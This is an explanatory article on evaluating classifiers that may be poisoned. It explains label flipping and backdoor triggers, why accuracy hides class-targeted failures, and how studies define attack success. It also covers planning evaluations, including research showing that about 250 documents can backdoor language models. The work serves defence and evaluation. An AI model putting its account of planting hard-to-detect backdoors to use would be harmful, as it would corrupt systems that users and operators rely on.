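# Evaluating classifiers that may be poisoned: what to measure besides accuracy

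## Poisoned classifiers and the counts used to judge them

A classifier is a program that sorts items into classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, files into malware and harmless software, or chatbot requests into harmful and acceptable ones. Its developers collect examples, label each with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then sort unlabelled items. Because the model learns its sorting rule from the data, anyone who can change the data can change the rule. This is the premise of NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from security agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A classifier is poisoned if an attacker has tampered with its training data or training process so that it makes errors the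 attacker wants.

Many classifiers output a score, and a person chooses the threshold that turns it into a verdict. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that scores each email between 0 and 1 and flags every email that scores above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, emails scoring 0.99 and 0.51 both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. Raising the threshold generally reduces both correct flags and false alarms. A classifier's errors therefore depend on the scores, which come from training, and on the threshold, which someone chooses afterwards. Poisoning changes the scores, but a badly chosen threshold can produce similar-looking errors.

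### Who can tamper with the training

Classifiers often learn from data that outsiders supply. Spam filters learn from user reports, and Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as legitimate. Some malware detectors learn from labels that antivirus engines assign, and members of the public can submit files to the services that run those engines. The adversary in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) only submits altered files to such services, and knows nothing about the detectors that will later learn from those files. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how data gathered from the web can be altered when domains that host parts of a public dataset expire and a new owner replaces their content.

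Labels may come from a different source than the items do. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, point to crowd workers and to teacher models, which are models whose answers serve as labels for training another. The attack they study changes only the labels, so inspecting the training images would reveal nothing. Insiders may also tamper with data, and the NSA guidance recommends that organisations guard against this from the moment the data arrives. Finally, a supplier may provide the finished model or the code that trains it, in which case a clean dataset is no evidence that the model is clean. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists control of the model and control of the source code as separate capabilities in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

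### What the attacker wants

The oldest aim of poisoning is to damage a classifier's performance in general. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues poisoned SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, and found that 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000 made it misclassify so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, produced general damage by assigning random wrong labels to images of handwritten digits. With 20% of the labels wrong, the accuracy of a logistic regression model fell from 90.05% to 83.00%. According to NIST, monitoring standard performance metrics usually exposes attacks of this sort. In the same experiments, a random forest trained on images of clothing with 20% of the labels wrong lost only 0.2 percentage points, or four images in a test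 set of 2,000. A loss that small is hard to notice, but it also means the attack did little harm, because the harm in this kind of attack is the loss of accuracy itself.

That inference fails when the attacker wants errors only on a chosen class, group or item. Nelson and colleagues describe a contractor who poisons a company's filter so that one rival's bid never reaches the inbox. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) gives an example in which changing two training labels out of thousands can make a classifier mistake a test image for the digit 4. In a test set of 10,000 images, one such error changes accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. An attacker may also target a whole group of inputs. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, describe an earlier experiment in which Sasaki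 and colleagues poisoned 15% of a malware detector's training set. The detector's miss rate rose above 80% for selected malware, while its performance on other malware and on harmless software barely changed.

A backdoored model errs when the input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker, and behaves normally otherwise. In the standard image version, the trigger is a small patch; Khan and Abusaqer used a white square of three by three pixels in one corner. NIST notes that backdoor attacks require control over test inputs as well as training data, because someone has to add the trigger to the item that is to be misclassified. Until then, there is no error to observe. Sasaki and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a model that errs on one type of malware without the attacker adding any pattern. This makes a large difference for measurement, because a tester can collect samples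 of a suspected type of malware but has no examples of an unknown trigger.

Each of these aims can push errors in either direction. Missed malware hurts the detector's operator and users, while a false alarm hurts the developer who sells the flagged software. Studies use the words "integrity" and "availability" differently. Nelson and colleagues use "integrity" for attacks that cause missed spam and "availability" for attacks that cause false alarms. Kozák and Jureček use "availability" for attacks that raise both kinds of error. NIST uses it for attacks that degrade a model indiscriminately, and classifies targeted and backdoor poisoning as integrity attacks.

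### The error table

Suppose a filter sees 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. Harmful messages are the positive items, the kind that the filter exists to flag. It flags 90% of them and 1% of the harmless ones. Every message falls into one of four cells:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (true positives, TP) | 99 (false positives, FP) | 189 |
| Passed | 10 (false negatives, FN) | 9,801 (true negatives, TN) | 9,811 |
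| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

All the basic rates are ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence, the share of positive items in the data: p = 100 / 10,000 = 1%.
- Detection rate, also called true positive rate (TPR) or recall: TP / (TP + FN) = 90 / 100 = 90%.
- False positive rate (FPR): FP / (FP + TN) = 99 / 9,900 = 1%.
- Precision, the share of flagged items that are truly positive: TP / (TP + FP) = 90 / 189 = 47.6%.
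- Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right: (TP + TN) / 10,000 = 9,891 / 10,000 = 98.91%.

Suppose a filter checks 10,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 90% of the harmful messages, which is 90, and 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which is 99. Its accuracy is 98.91%, but more than half of its alarms are false.

The detection rate uses only the harmful column and the false positive rate only the harmless one, so neither depends on how many harmful messages the tester happened to include. Accuracy and precision mix the columns, and prevalence enters both:

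accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

On a test set that is half harmful, the same filter with the same threshold drops to 94.5% accuracy but rises to 98.9% precision. Balanced test sets are common in research. For example, Kozák and Jureček evaluated their poisoned detectors on 200,000 files, half of them malicious. Precision measured on such a set would be misleadingly high for anyone who runs the detector on ordinary traffic.

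### Rules that give one answer

Poisoning can reduce a classifier to a degenerate decision rule, which gives the same answer, or nearly the same, whatever the input. This may happen for all inputs or only for one kind of input, as when a filter passes every message written in one language but works properly on the rest. On the affected inputs, a rule that flags everything has a detection rate and a false positive rate of 100%, while a rule that passes everything has 0% for both. In either case, the verdict carries no information about the message. Users soon complain when everything is flagged, but a rule that passes everything attracts little notice and can even score well on accuracy when harmful items are rare.

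The strongest attack that Nelson and colleagues simulated nearly produced a filter that flags everything. It quickly led SpamBayes to label all legitimate mail as spam and only marginally changed how it treated real spam. A filter can also pass nearly everything without an attacker. Google points out that a very high threshold sends almost all email, including spam, to the inbox.

It is worth checking a classifier's scores before concluding that it can no longer discriminate. The SpamBayes attacks raised the scores of legitimate mail but tended to raise those of spam too, and Nelson and colleagues reasoned that new thresholds might still separate them. Moving the threshold can repair much of the damage if harmful messages still score above harmless ones, but no threshold will help if the scores no longer differ between the two groups.

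### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Research on backdoors usually reports both accuracy on clean data, meaning unaltered test items, and the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacked test items to which the model gives the label the attacker chose. To compute ASR, Khan and Abusaqer stamp the trigger onto test images from outside the attacker's target class and count how many the model assigns to the target class.

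Their results show why clean accuracy alone is not enough to judge a classifier. With 5% of the digit images poisoned, logistic regression scored 90.10% on clean data, slightly above the 90.05% it scored without poisoning, but its attack success rate was 98.56%. Across all 18 backdoored models, the attack success rate ranged from 96.67% to 100%. The largest drop in clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, in a linear model with a fifth of its training set poisoned. These are small models tested on easy images with a conspicuous trigger, so the near-perfect success rates may not be typical of other backdoors.

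Dey and Islam found a comparable loss in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. After an attack that changed 3% of the training labels, clean accuracy averaged 89.47% over three training runs, and the network gave the attacker's answer for 99.73% of triggered images. The same network trained on clean labels reached 92.57%. The three-point drop could serve as a warning sign, but measuring it requires a reference model trained by the same procedure on the same data without the poison. Testers often don't have one, and 89.47% is an unremarkable score on its own.

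Attack success rates from different studies may not be comparable because studies define the rate differently. Khan and Abusaqer divide by all triggered items outside the target class, while Dey and Islam divide by the 1,000 test images of a single source class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines the rate over triggered test inputs but doesn't specify whether inputs that already belong to the target class count as successes. Zero is also not always the right baseline, because a clean model already misclassifies some inputs as the target class, such as dogs as cats.

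Low error on training and validation data does not show that a classifier is free of backdoors. Manoj and Blum, in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, use the example of a spam filter whose training set contains spam with a hidden mark and the label "not spam". A model that has learned the backdoor classifies these messages as "not spam", which matches their labels, so the backdoor keeps training error low. Validation data, which developers hold back from training to check the result, don't reveal the backdoor either. If they are clean, the mark never appears in them. If the developer split them off from the same poisoned collection, the marked messages carry the attacker's label, and classifying them as "not spam" again counts as correct.

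Manoj and Blum make this precise for classifiers with two classes. Write h\* for the true labelling, ĥ for the learned model, t for the attacker's answer and patch(x) for item x with the trigger added. The attack succeeds if, among items whose true label is not t,

Pr[ĥ(patch(x)) = t] ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the failure rate that the attacker tolerates. The condition concerns only patched items, so ĥ can meet it and still agree with h\* on ordinary data with probability 1. In that case a clean test set cannot expose the backdoor however large it is. What makes this possible is spare room in the model, which they call memorization capacity: roughly, how many regions outside the ordinary data the model can learn by heart without disturbing its normal answers. For linear classifiers whose inputs have d coordinates while the real data vary in only s directions, the capacity is at least d − s. Where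 it is zero, the attack as they define it cannot succeed. They also show that the number of poisoned examples required does not grow with the clean training set, so the poisoned fraction can become vanishingly small.

In the running example, a backdoored filter could reproduce the table above exactly, with 90 caught, 10 missed and 99 false alarms, and still pass all 100 harmful messages once they carried the trigger. The two customary measures would then be a clean accuracy of 98.91% and an attack success rate of 100%. A researcher who planted the backdoor can calculate the attack success rate because they know the trigger. Someone who receives a suspect model usually does not, so they cannot calculate this rate when it would be most useful.

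Evaluation can involve two different tasks. The first is testing a single suspect model, which means choosing the test items, setting the threshold, counting errors overall and within groups, and searching for triggers. The second is scoring a model scanner, a tool that takes a whole model and judges whether it is poisoned. NIST describes several such tools, including one that is itself a classifier trained on other models. The same error table works for scanners, but it counts models instead of messages. A true positive is a poisoned model that the scanner flags, and a false positive is a clean model that it flags. Each model in the table requires a full training run, so 10,000 test models are much harder to collect than 10,000 emails.

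## How accuracy stays high when a classifier stops discriminating

The example filter classifies 98.91% of its 10,000 messages correctly. A rule that passes every message scores 99.00%, because it is right about all 9,900 harmless messages and wrong about only the 100 harmful ones. If the filter stopped blocking anything, an operator who watched only accuracy would see a small improvement.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

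Take a test set of N items with prevalence p. It contains pN positive items, and the classifier answers a share TPR of them correctly. It also contains (1 − p)N harmless items, of which the classifier answers a share 1 − FPR correctly. Adding the two counts of correct answers and dividing by N gives the formula from the previous section:

accuracy = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − FPR)

Accuracy is the average of a classifier's success rates on harmful and harmless messages, weighted by each class's share of the test set. At a prevalence of 1%, success on harmless messages weighs 99 times as much as success on harmful ones. If the example filter's detection rate fell from 90% to zero and nothing else changed, its accuracy would drop by only 0.01 × 90 = 0.9 percentage points. If its false alarm rate also fell from 1% to zero, it would gain 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 points, leaving its accuracy 0.09 points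 higher than before.

Subtracting the score of the rule that passes everything, which is 1 − p, shows when a filter beats that rule:

accuracy − (1 − p) = p × TPR − (1 − p) × FPR

The right-hand side is the share of messages that are true alarms minus the share that are false alarms. A filter is therefore more accurate than the rule that passes everything only if its precision exceeds 50%, meaning that more than half of its alarms are true. The example filter raises 90 true alarms and 99 false ones in 10,000 messages, so its accuracy is 0.09 percentage points lower than that rule's. It may still be well worth having, because most operators would accept a false alarm or two for each attack caught, while accuracy gives equal weight to a false alarm and a missed attack.

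### Constant rules on different test sets

A rule that ignores its input need not give the same answer every time. Suppose it flags a random share q of all items. Its detection rate and false positive rate then both equal q on average, and the formula becomes

accuracy = (1 − p) − q × (1 − 2p)

As q goes from 0 to 1, the expected accuracy of such a rule changes linearly from 1 − p to p, so it cannot exceed the larger of the two, which is the share of the more common class. Accuracy clearly above that share is therefore evidence that a classifier discriminates at least a little. Accuracy below it does not show whether the classifier discriminates, since the working filter also scores below it.

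The table applies the formula to the working filter and to the two constant rules, on test sets with different shares of harmful messages.

| | 1% harmful | 50% harmful | 90% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working filter (TPR 90%, FPR 1%) | 98.91% | 94.5% | 90.9% |
| Passes everything | 99.0% | 50% | 10% |
| Flags everything | 1% | 50% | 90% |

Whoever chooses the test items also determines, perhaps unintentionally, whether accuracy can reveal a filter that flags everything or one that passes everything. On ordinary traffic, where harmful messages are rare, flagging everything lowers accuracy sharply, while passing everything barely changes it. On a test set built mostly from known attacks, flagging everything lowers accuracy by only 0.9 points, while passing everything lowers it by about 81.

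On a balanced test set, the accuracy of both constant rules drops by 44.5 points to 50%, which reveals that neither discriminates. A coin toss also scores 50%, so accuracy on this set can't distinguish the two rules from each other or from chance. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the success rates on the two classes, gives constant rules 50% on any mixture of the classes.

### A detector that misses more attacks and scores higher

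Poisoning can also move a detector only partway towards giving the same answer for every input. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) trained a small intrusion detector built around a simulated quantum circuit to recognise denial-of-service traffic. The training pool held 2,000 samples, including 1,134 attacks, and they relabelled 56, 113 or 170 of the attacks as benign before training. The test set held 284 attack samples and 216 benign ones.

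The first three columns below give the changes and the published error rates. The last two give accuracy, calculated from the formula, first for the mixture in that test set and then for hypothetical traffic in which 1% of samples are attacks.

| Attack labels changed | Attacks missed | False positive rate | Accuracy, 57% attacks | Accuracy, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11.1% | 95.2% | 89.0% |
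| 10% | 0% | 5.1% | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 15% | 38.7% | 2.8% | 76.8% | 96.8% |

With 15% of the attack labels changed, the detector is the worst of the three on the laboratory mixture. On traffic with 1% attacks, it would be the most accurate, even though it would miss nearly four in ten attacks. Compared with the 5% version, its additional missed attacks would lower its accuracy on this traffic by 0.4 points, but its lower false positive rate would raise it by 8.2 points. All three would be less accurate than a rule that lets all traffic through. These estimates assume that the error rates would be the same on ordinary traffic, which data from a single Friday afternoon can't guarantee.

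Ajmal and colleagues publish accuracies of 86.8%, 90.2% and 76.4%, each averaged over five training runs from different random starting points, whereas the error rates appear to come from the one run selected for each poisoning level. Damage can also go unnoticed, even on a fairly balanced test set, because accuracy varies so much between runs. Without any poisoning, the detector averaged 85.5% with a standard deviation of 8.0 points, so a single run that scored 76% would be little more than one standard deviation below the mean. The clearer sign of poisoning was how closely the runs agreed. At 15% poisoning, all five ended within 0.8 points of the same accuracy, which the researchers take as a sign that the corrupted labels drove every run to the same degraded solution. The validation data also had corrupted labels, so they weren't a reliable basis for choosing the best run.

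### The spam filter that flagged legitimate mail

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes an attack that pushed a filter in the opposite direction, towards flagging everything. The filter, SpamBayes, scores each word by how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. The attack messages were correctly labelled as spam but full of ordinary words, so training on them raised the scores of words that also appear in legitimate mail. One version used the 90,000 most common words in a collection of Usenet postings. When these messages made up 1% of the training mail, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

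The effect on spam was marginal, and the researchers plotted results for legitimate mail only. This was a good choice because the same damage could produce very different accuracy on different test sets. Their experiments used mail that was 50% or 75% spam. If the poisoned filter still caught every spam message but misclassified 36% of the legitimate mail, its accuracy would be 82% on the first mixture and 91% on the second. Under the strongest simulated attack, which led the filter to label all legitimate mail as spam, accuracy would be 50% and 75%, although the user would lose every legitimate message in both cases.

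SpamBayes can also answer "unsure", which it does by default for messages that score between 0.15 and 0.9. A third constant rule is therefore to call everything unsure, which saves the user no time. How a tester counts these answers can decide the result. If the tester leaves out unsure messages, a filter that labels only three messages in a thousand as spam or legitimate, and gets those three right, has an accuracy of 100%. Nelson and colleagues treated a legitimate message marked unsure as nearly as bad as one marked spam.

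Their attempted repair had the same problem. To test whether new thresholds could separate spam from legitimate mail, they trained the filter on half of the poisoned mail and used the other half to choose the thresholds. The filter then never classified legitimate mail as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it marked almost all spam unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail. The repair would have looked successful to anyone who checked only legitimate mail. The researchers concede that the new thresholds didn't separate the two kinds adequately, though their conclusion lists the method among "two successful defenses".

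### When only one class fails

The same arithmetic extends to any number of classes. Let class k make up a share s(k) of the test set, and let r(k) be its recall, the share of its items that the classifier assigns to it. Then

accuracy = s(1) × r(1) + s(2) × r(2) + … + s(K) × r(K)

Suppose poisoning lowers the recall of one class c from r(c) to r′(c) and leaves the others alone. Every other term cancels, so

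loss of accuracy = s(c) × (r(c) − r′(c)) ≤ s(c) × r(c) ≤ s(c)

If the other classes keep their recall, accuracy can fall by at most the failing class's share of the test set. When a class makes up 3% of the items, the classifier can stop recognising it altogether and lose no more than three percentage points of accuracy. The loss is even smaller if the reference model rarely recognised the class to begin with. Accuracy can fall further if the other classes get worse, but if they get better, perhaps because the classifier no longer mistakes their items for the failing class, the gain can offset some or all of the loss.

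Nelson and colleagues encountered the limiting case, although they did not describe it in these terms. Another of their defences trains a small filter with and without a candidate message, counts how many of 50 validation messages change from right to wrong, and rejects the candidate if too many do. Each attack message full of ordinary words reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter correctly passed by at least 6.8 on average. Ordinary spam never reduced it by more than 4.4, so a simple cutoff rejected every attack message and no others.

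The cutoff failed against attack messages aimed at a single future email. With 300 attack messages and correct guesses for only 30% of the target's words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of 20 targets. The target email was not among the validation messages, so a change in its classification did not affect the count.

A test set can also lack a whole class. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker takes items from a class that the developer never declared and labels them as one of the known classes. For example, a developer might train a classifier to tell cars from buses, while the attacker adds pictures of trams labelled "bus" to the training data. The model learns to treat trams as buses. A test set built from the declared classes contains no trams, so this error can't lower the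 measured accuracy. To measure the attack, an evaluator needs to collect new items from the undeclared class and count how many the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class.

### Trucks classified as cars

A single-author preprint from 2026 applies the class-share bound to a network that recognises vehicles by their sound. The data come from a public collection described in *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024), which covers six vehicle types and was recorded at 20 points in both free-flowing and standing traffic. About 9,600 clips are converted into spectrograms, pictures of how strong each pitch is over time, and a small image-recognition network is trained on them. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips and trucks a little under 3%. Trained on clean labels, the network is 87.6% accurate.

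The simulated attacker changes 48 labels, 0.5% of the dataset, from "truck" to "car". Over three training runs, the poisoned network classified 95.7% of test trucks as cars (95% confidence interval 88% to 100%), with no detectable change in overall accuracy. According to the preprint, this is unavoidable because misclassifying every truck would lower accuracy only by the trucks' share of the test set, which is smaller than the ordinary variation between training runs. Monitoring overall accuracy is therefore, according to the same analysis, provably insufficient for classes this small, whatever the network or the attack.

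The arithmetic is sound if accuracy on the other classes doesn't change. It limits how far an attack can lower overall accuracy, but doesn't predict whether the attack will work. The limit also depends on the test set. If the six vehicle types were equally common in testing, the same failure could lower accuracy by about 16 points, which would be hard to miss. The attack changed only 0.5% of the labels, but those 48 labels covered nearly a fifth of the roughly 260 trucks in the dataset, and a larger fraction of the trucks used for training.

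A companion experiment adds a trigger, a small patch on the spectrogram. The poisoned network classified 94.87% of trucks as cars both with and without the patch. The patch had no measurable effect because the network had stopped recognising trucks altogether. The preprint acknowledges this and describes the attack as having degenerated into label flipping. A tester who tried only trucks with the patch would have reported a backdoor with a 95% success rate.

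The attack may have caused only part of the failure. Always answering "car" would score 84.4%, just 3.2 points below the clean network's 87.6%. The other five vehicle types make up 15.6% of the clips, so if the clean network got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other vehicles. It may have recognised more of them while getting some cars wrong, but neither case suggests that it was reliable on rare vehicles.

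The preprint nevertheless reports a clean floor of about 0%, so the reference model almost never called a truck a car. If that model had recognised nearly all trucks, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to roughly 85%, but accuracy did not change. The floor could still be correct. The reference model might have mistaken trucks for some other vehicle, leaving little accuracy to lose. It might have called many cars trucks and stopped doing so after the poisoning, which would offset the loss. Or variation between three training runs might have hidden the drop. The simplest explanation, however, is that the reference model already called many trucks cars, so part of the 95.7% is ordinary error and the floor is well above zero. A table of how the reference model classified each truck would show whether this is right.

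The number of trucks was probably small as well. A rate of 94.87% equals 37 out of 39, and 95.7% matches 112 out of 117, or three runs over the same 39 trucks. If so, the reported result is two trucks short of total failure. The experiment illustrates the bound well, but it is weak evidence that 48 wrong labels can destroy a network's ability to recognize a class it had properly learned.

### Label flipping and backdoors on balanced data

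The experiments by Khan and Abusaqer avoid the problem of a dominant class. Their digits and clothing images each come in ten classes of about equal size, so a constant answer scores around 10%, far below any of their trained models. Losing one class completely could cost up to ten points. They trained each model on 8,000 images and tested it on 2,000, comparing random label flipping with a backdoor at three poisoning rates. These are the results with 20% of the training set poisoned:

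| Data and model | Accuracy without poison | Loss from label flipping (points) | Loss from backdoor (points) | Attack success rate of backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 90.05% | 7.05 | 0.25 | 98.84% |
| Digits, linear SVM | 84.00% | 4.95 | 1.15 | 99.56% |
| Digits, random forest | 94.75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 100% |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 82.95% | 5.00 | 0.95 | 98.67% |
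| Clothing, linear SVM | 76.65% | 6.00 | 3.30 | 99.39% |
| Clothing, random forest | 84.55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 100% |

A linear support vector machine (SVM) separates classes with straight boundaries, as logistic regression does. A random forest takes a vote among many decision trees. With the same data, model and poisoning rate, label flipping lowered accuracy more than the backdoor did in 17 of the 18 comparisons. Khan and Abusaqer conclude that the backdoor is the more covert of the two attacks.

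That conclusion is less useful to someone with a single suspect model. The backdoored SVM lost 3.3 points on clothing, over four times as much as any random forest lost to label flipping. So even a tester who has a reference model to measure the loss against can't tell from its size which attack caused it. The loss isn't a reliable guide to the amount of poison either. On clothing, the random forest lost 0.70 points with 5% of its labels wrong, 0.60 with 10% and only 0.20 with 20%. These differences amount to at most ten test images, and all the results come from one random seed, so the differences may well be due to chance.

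The paper doesn't report how often untriggered images were assigned to the attacker's target class, the check that showed the vehicle backdoor was a collapsed class. On balanced data, accuracy can partly make up for this omission. The backdoored SVM with the largest loss was 73.35% accurate on clean clothing images, so it made 533 errors in 2,000. If all 533 were images from other classes assigned to the target class, they would be 29.6% of the 1,800 images from other classes. With the trigger, the rate was 99.39%, so at least about 70 points of the attack success rate must come from the trigger. The same calculation is useless for the vehicle network, because trucks are so rare that it could misclassify all of them and still be 87.6% accurate.

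## Planning the security evaluation

Several results in the previous section are hard to interpret because of choices the researchers made before training, such as using a single random seed or corrupted validation labels. Settling these choices in a written plan takes little effort and may avoid having to retrain every model later.

Ordinary performance tests assume that future data will resemble the data already collected. An attacker can break this assumption, so *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) recommends a what-if analysis. Before deploying the classifier, the designer describes a possible attacker, works out how that attacker would change the training or test data, builds datasets with those changes, and measures the classifier's performance on them.

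This kind of simulation shows how much damage a given amount of poison would do to a training procedure, but not whether a particular suspect model is already poisoned, which requires comparing the model with clean ones. One plan can cover both tasks because they depend on the same decisions.

Poor planning is common even in strong research. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from four leading security conferences for ten pitfalls. Sampling bias, meaning data that don't represent the real problem, affected 90% of the papers at least partly. Data snooping, which is training or tuning with information that would not be available in practice, affected 73%. Unsuitable descriptions of the attacker, laboratory-only tests and unsuitable performance measures each affected more than half, and the rarest pitfall affected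 17%. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a similar study of research with large language models, reports that papers discussed only 15.71% of their pitfalls and that none discussed the risk of poisoned data from internet scraping.

### What the attacker can change, knows and wants

Biggio and colleagues describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal includes which error the attacker wants to cause and how widely, from one chosen email to all harmful traffic. Knowledge covers what the attacker knows about the training data, features, learning algorithm and trained parameters, and any feedback the attacker gets by submitting items and seeing the verdicts. Capability covers whether the attacker can alter training data, test data or both, how many items of each class, and which features. After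 writing these down, the tester can look for the most damaging attack that fits them.

One of their examples is an intrusion detector that learns to recognize normal network traffic from packets collected during operation. The attacker wants malicious packets to pass as normal, and knows the features and the type of classifier but not the training data or the parameters. The attacker can inject packets until they make up half of the training data, but can't alter the test packets. The researchers set the limit at half because they consider it unrealistic for an attacker to control most of the training data.

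A tester who decides which errors to count before the test can't later leave out the ones that make the results look worse. If Nelson and colleagues had listed undetected spam as a failure beforehand, they could not have counted their new thresholds as a successful defence.

Stating the attacker's capability helps keep readers from applying a result to attackers it doesn't cover. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, found that an attacker who can set a model's parameters directly can plant a backdoor that is harder to detect and remove than one planted through data alone. A procedure that withstands poisoned data may therefore still be unsafe if an untrusted supplier delivers the finished model.

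The upper limit on the amount of poison should come from evidence about how much training data an attacker could alter or add. For web data, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of a typical dataset for training language models. For a spam filter, the limit might be the number of reports that fake accounts could file before anyone noticed.

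An attacker's knowledge is harder to estimate, so it is safer to assume the attacker knows a lot. An attacker who knows less can't do more damage. Arp and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who know how the system works, following Kerckhoffs's principle that security should not depend on keeping the design secret.

### The number and share of poisoned examples

The poisoned share of a dataset is n / N, where n is the number of poisoned examples and N is the total number of examples. Studies often report only this share, which implicitly assumes that an attacker needs more poison as the dataset grows. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained larger models on proportionally more text,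 about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter in the main runs. The backdoor they planted made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The table contrasts the number of poisoned documents with their share of the training text. The last column gives the number of documents an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the training text, a share used in earlier research. The figures are based on an average length of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

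| Model parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Testing the largest model only with 0.1% of its training data poisoned would have simulated an attacker with over 600 times as many poisoned documents as were enough for the attack to succeed.

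A likely reason is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on more of them does little to weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned examples to learn the backdoor. This would explain why attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them were packed into the same step. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text.

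The same pattern appeared when they fine-tuned existing chat models (trained them further on a smaller dataset). Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well a given number of poisoned ones worked. The figure of 250 is not a general constant, because the researchers tested only language models with simple planted behaviours. They also did not test whether backdoors from the initial training survive the safety training that normally follows, though further training on clean text weakened one of the backdoors.

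When an attack uses wrong labels without a trigger, the share of the class that is mislabelled should matter more than it does for a backdoor, because a truck labelled "car" contradicts every correctly labelled truck in the dataset. In the vehicle experiment, the mislabelled trucks were a very small share of the dataset but nearly a fifth of all the trucks. A report should therefore state the number of poisoned examples, their share of the whole dataset, and their share of the class under attack.

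Varying the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size can't separate number from share, because both rise together. The tester needs at least two dataset sizes. In this design, each amount is four times the one before, and the larger dataset is four times the smaller:

| Poisoned messages added | Share with 25,000 clean messages | Share with 100,000 clean messages |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.10% | 0.025% |
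| 100 | 0.40% | 0.10% |
| 400 | 1.6% | 0.40% |
| 1,600 | 6.0% | 1.6% |

If the number determines the damage, the two results in each row will be similar. If the share determines it, the result for 100 messages in the small dataset will match the result for 400 in the large one, and so on down the table.

The range of poison amounts also has to start low enough to include one that fails. The smallest amount that Khan and Abusaqer tried was 5% of 8,000 images, or about 400, and their backdoors already worked almost every time, so their results don't show how little poison the attack needs. Souly and colleagues included an amount that failed, which places the minimum for their attack somewhere between 100 and 250 documents.

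Lukas and Kerschbaum found that backdoors planted with more poisoned examples are harder to remove but easier to detect. The most dangerous amount of poison may therefore lie in the middle, where a test of only the two extremes would miss it.

### Reference models and their substitutes

Without a clean model for comparison, a tester can mistake ordinary weakness for poisoning, as may have happened in the vehicle experiment. Testers should train several clean reference models from different random starting points, using the same code, settings and amount of data as the suspect model. A single run would have been a poor baseline for Ajmal and colleagues' intrusion detector, because its accuracy varied widely even without poison.

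In a simulation, the tester adds the poison and can get a reference model by training without it. Getting a reference for a suspect model is harder, because retraining on the supplier's dataset reproduces any poison in it. The tester may then compare two equally damaged models and conclude that nothing is wrong. This comparison can reveal tampering with the training code or the finished model, but not with the data. To check the data, the tester has to replace whatever an attacker could have reached, such as user-reported labels, with trusted examples.

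When the training data are unavailable, the tester has weaker options. An older version of the classifier may predate the tampering, but it was trained on older data. The tester could also train a model with similar code on a trusted dataset of the same kind, but differences between it and the classifier may come from the data.

A third option is to repair a copy of the suspect model and compare the two. Lukas and Kerschbaum retrain the copy on a small trusted dataset so that its internal representations of images differ as much as possible from the original's, while it still classifies the trusted images correctly. They then search for patterns that affect the suspect model more than the repaired copy. Both models keep similar ordinary weaknesses, so a large difference suggests a planted trigger. The defences needed trusted images equal to 1% of the training set for CIFAR-10 (500 images)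 and 2.5% for the much larger ImageNet. The defences mitigated every attack tested and reduced accuracy by at most 2%.

A repaired copy is a poor substitute for a reference model. If the repair fails, both models contain the backdoor and comparing them may not reveal it. If the copy performs better on some class, the extra training on good data may be the reason, rather than the removal of poison. The tester can check for this by applying the same repair to a model known to be clean, if one exists.

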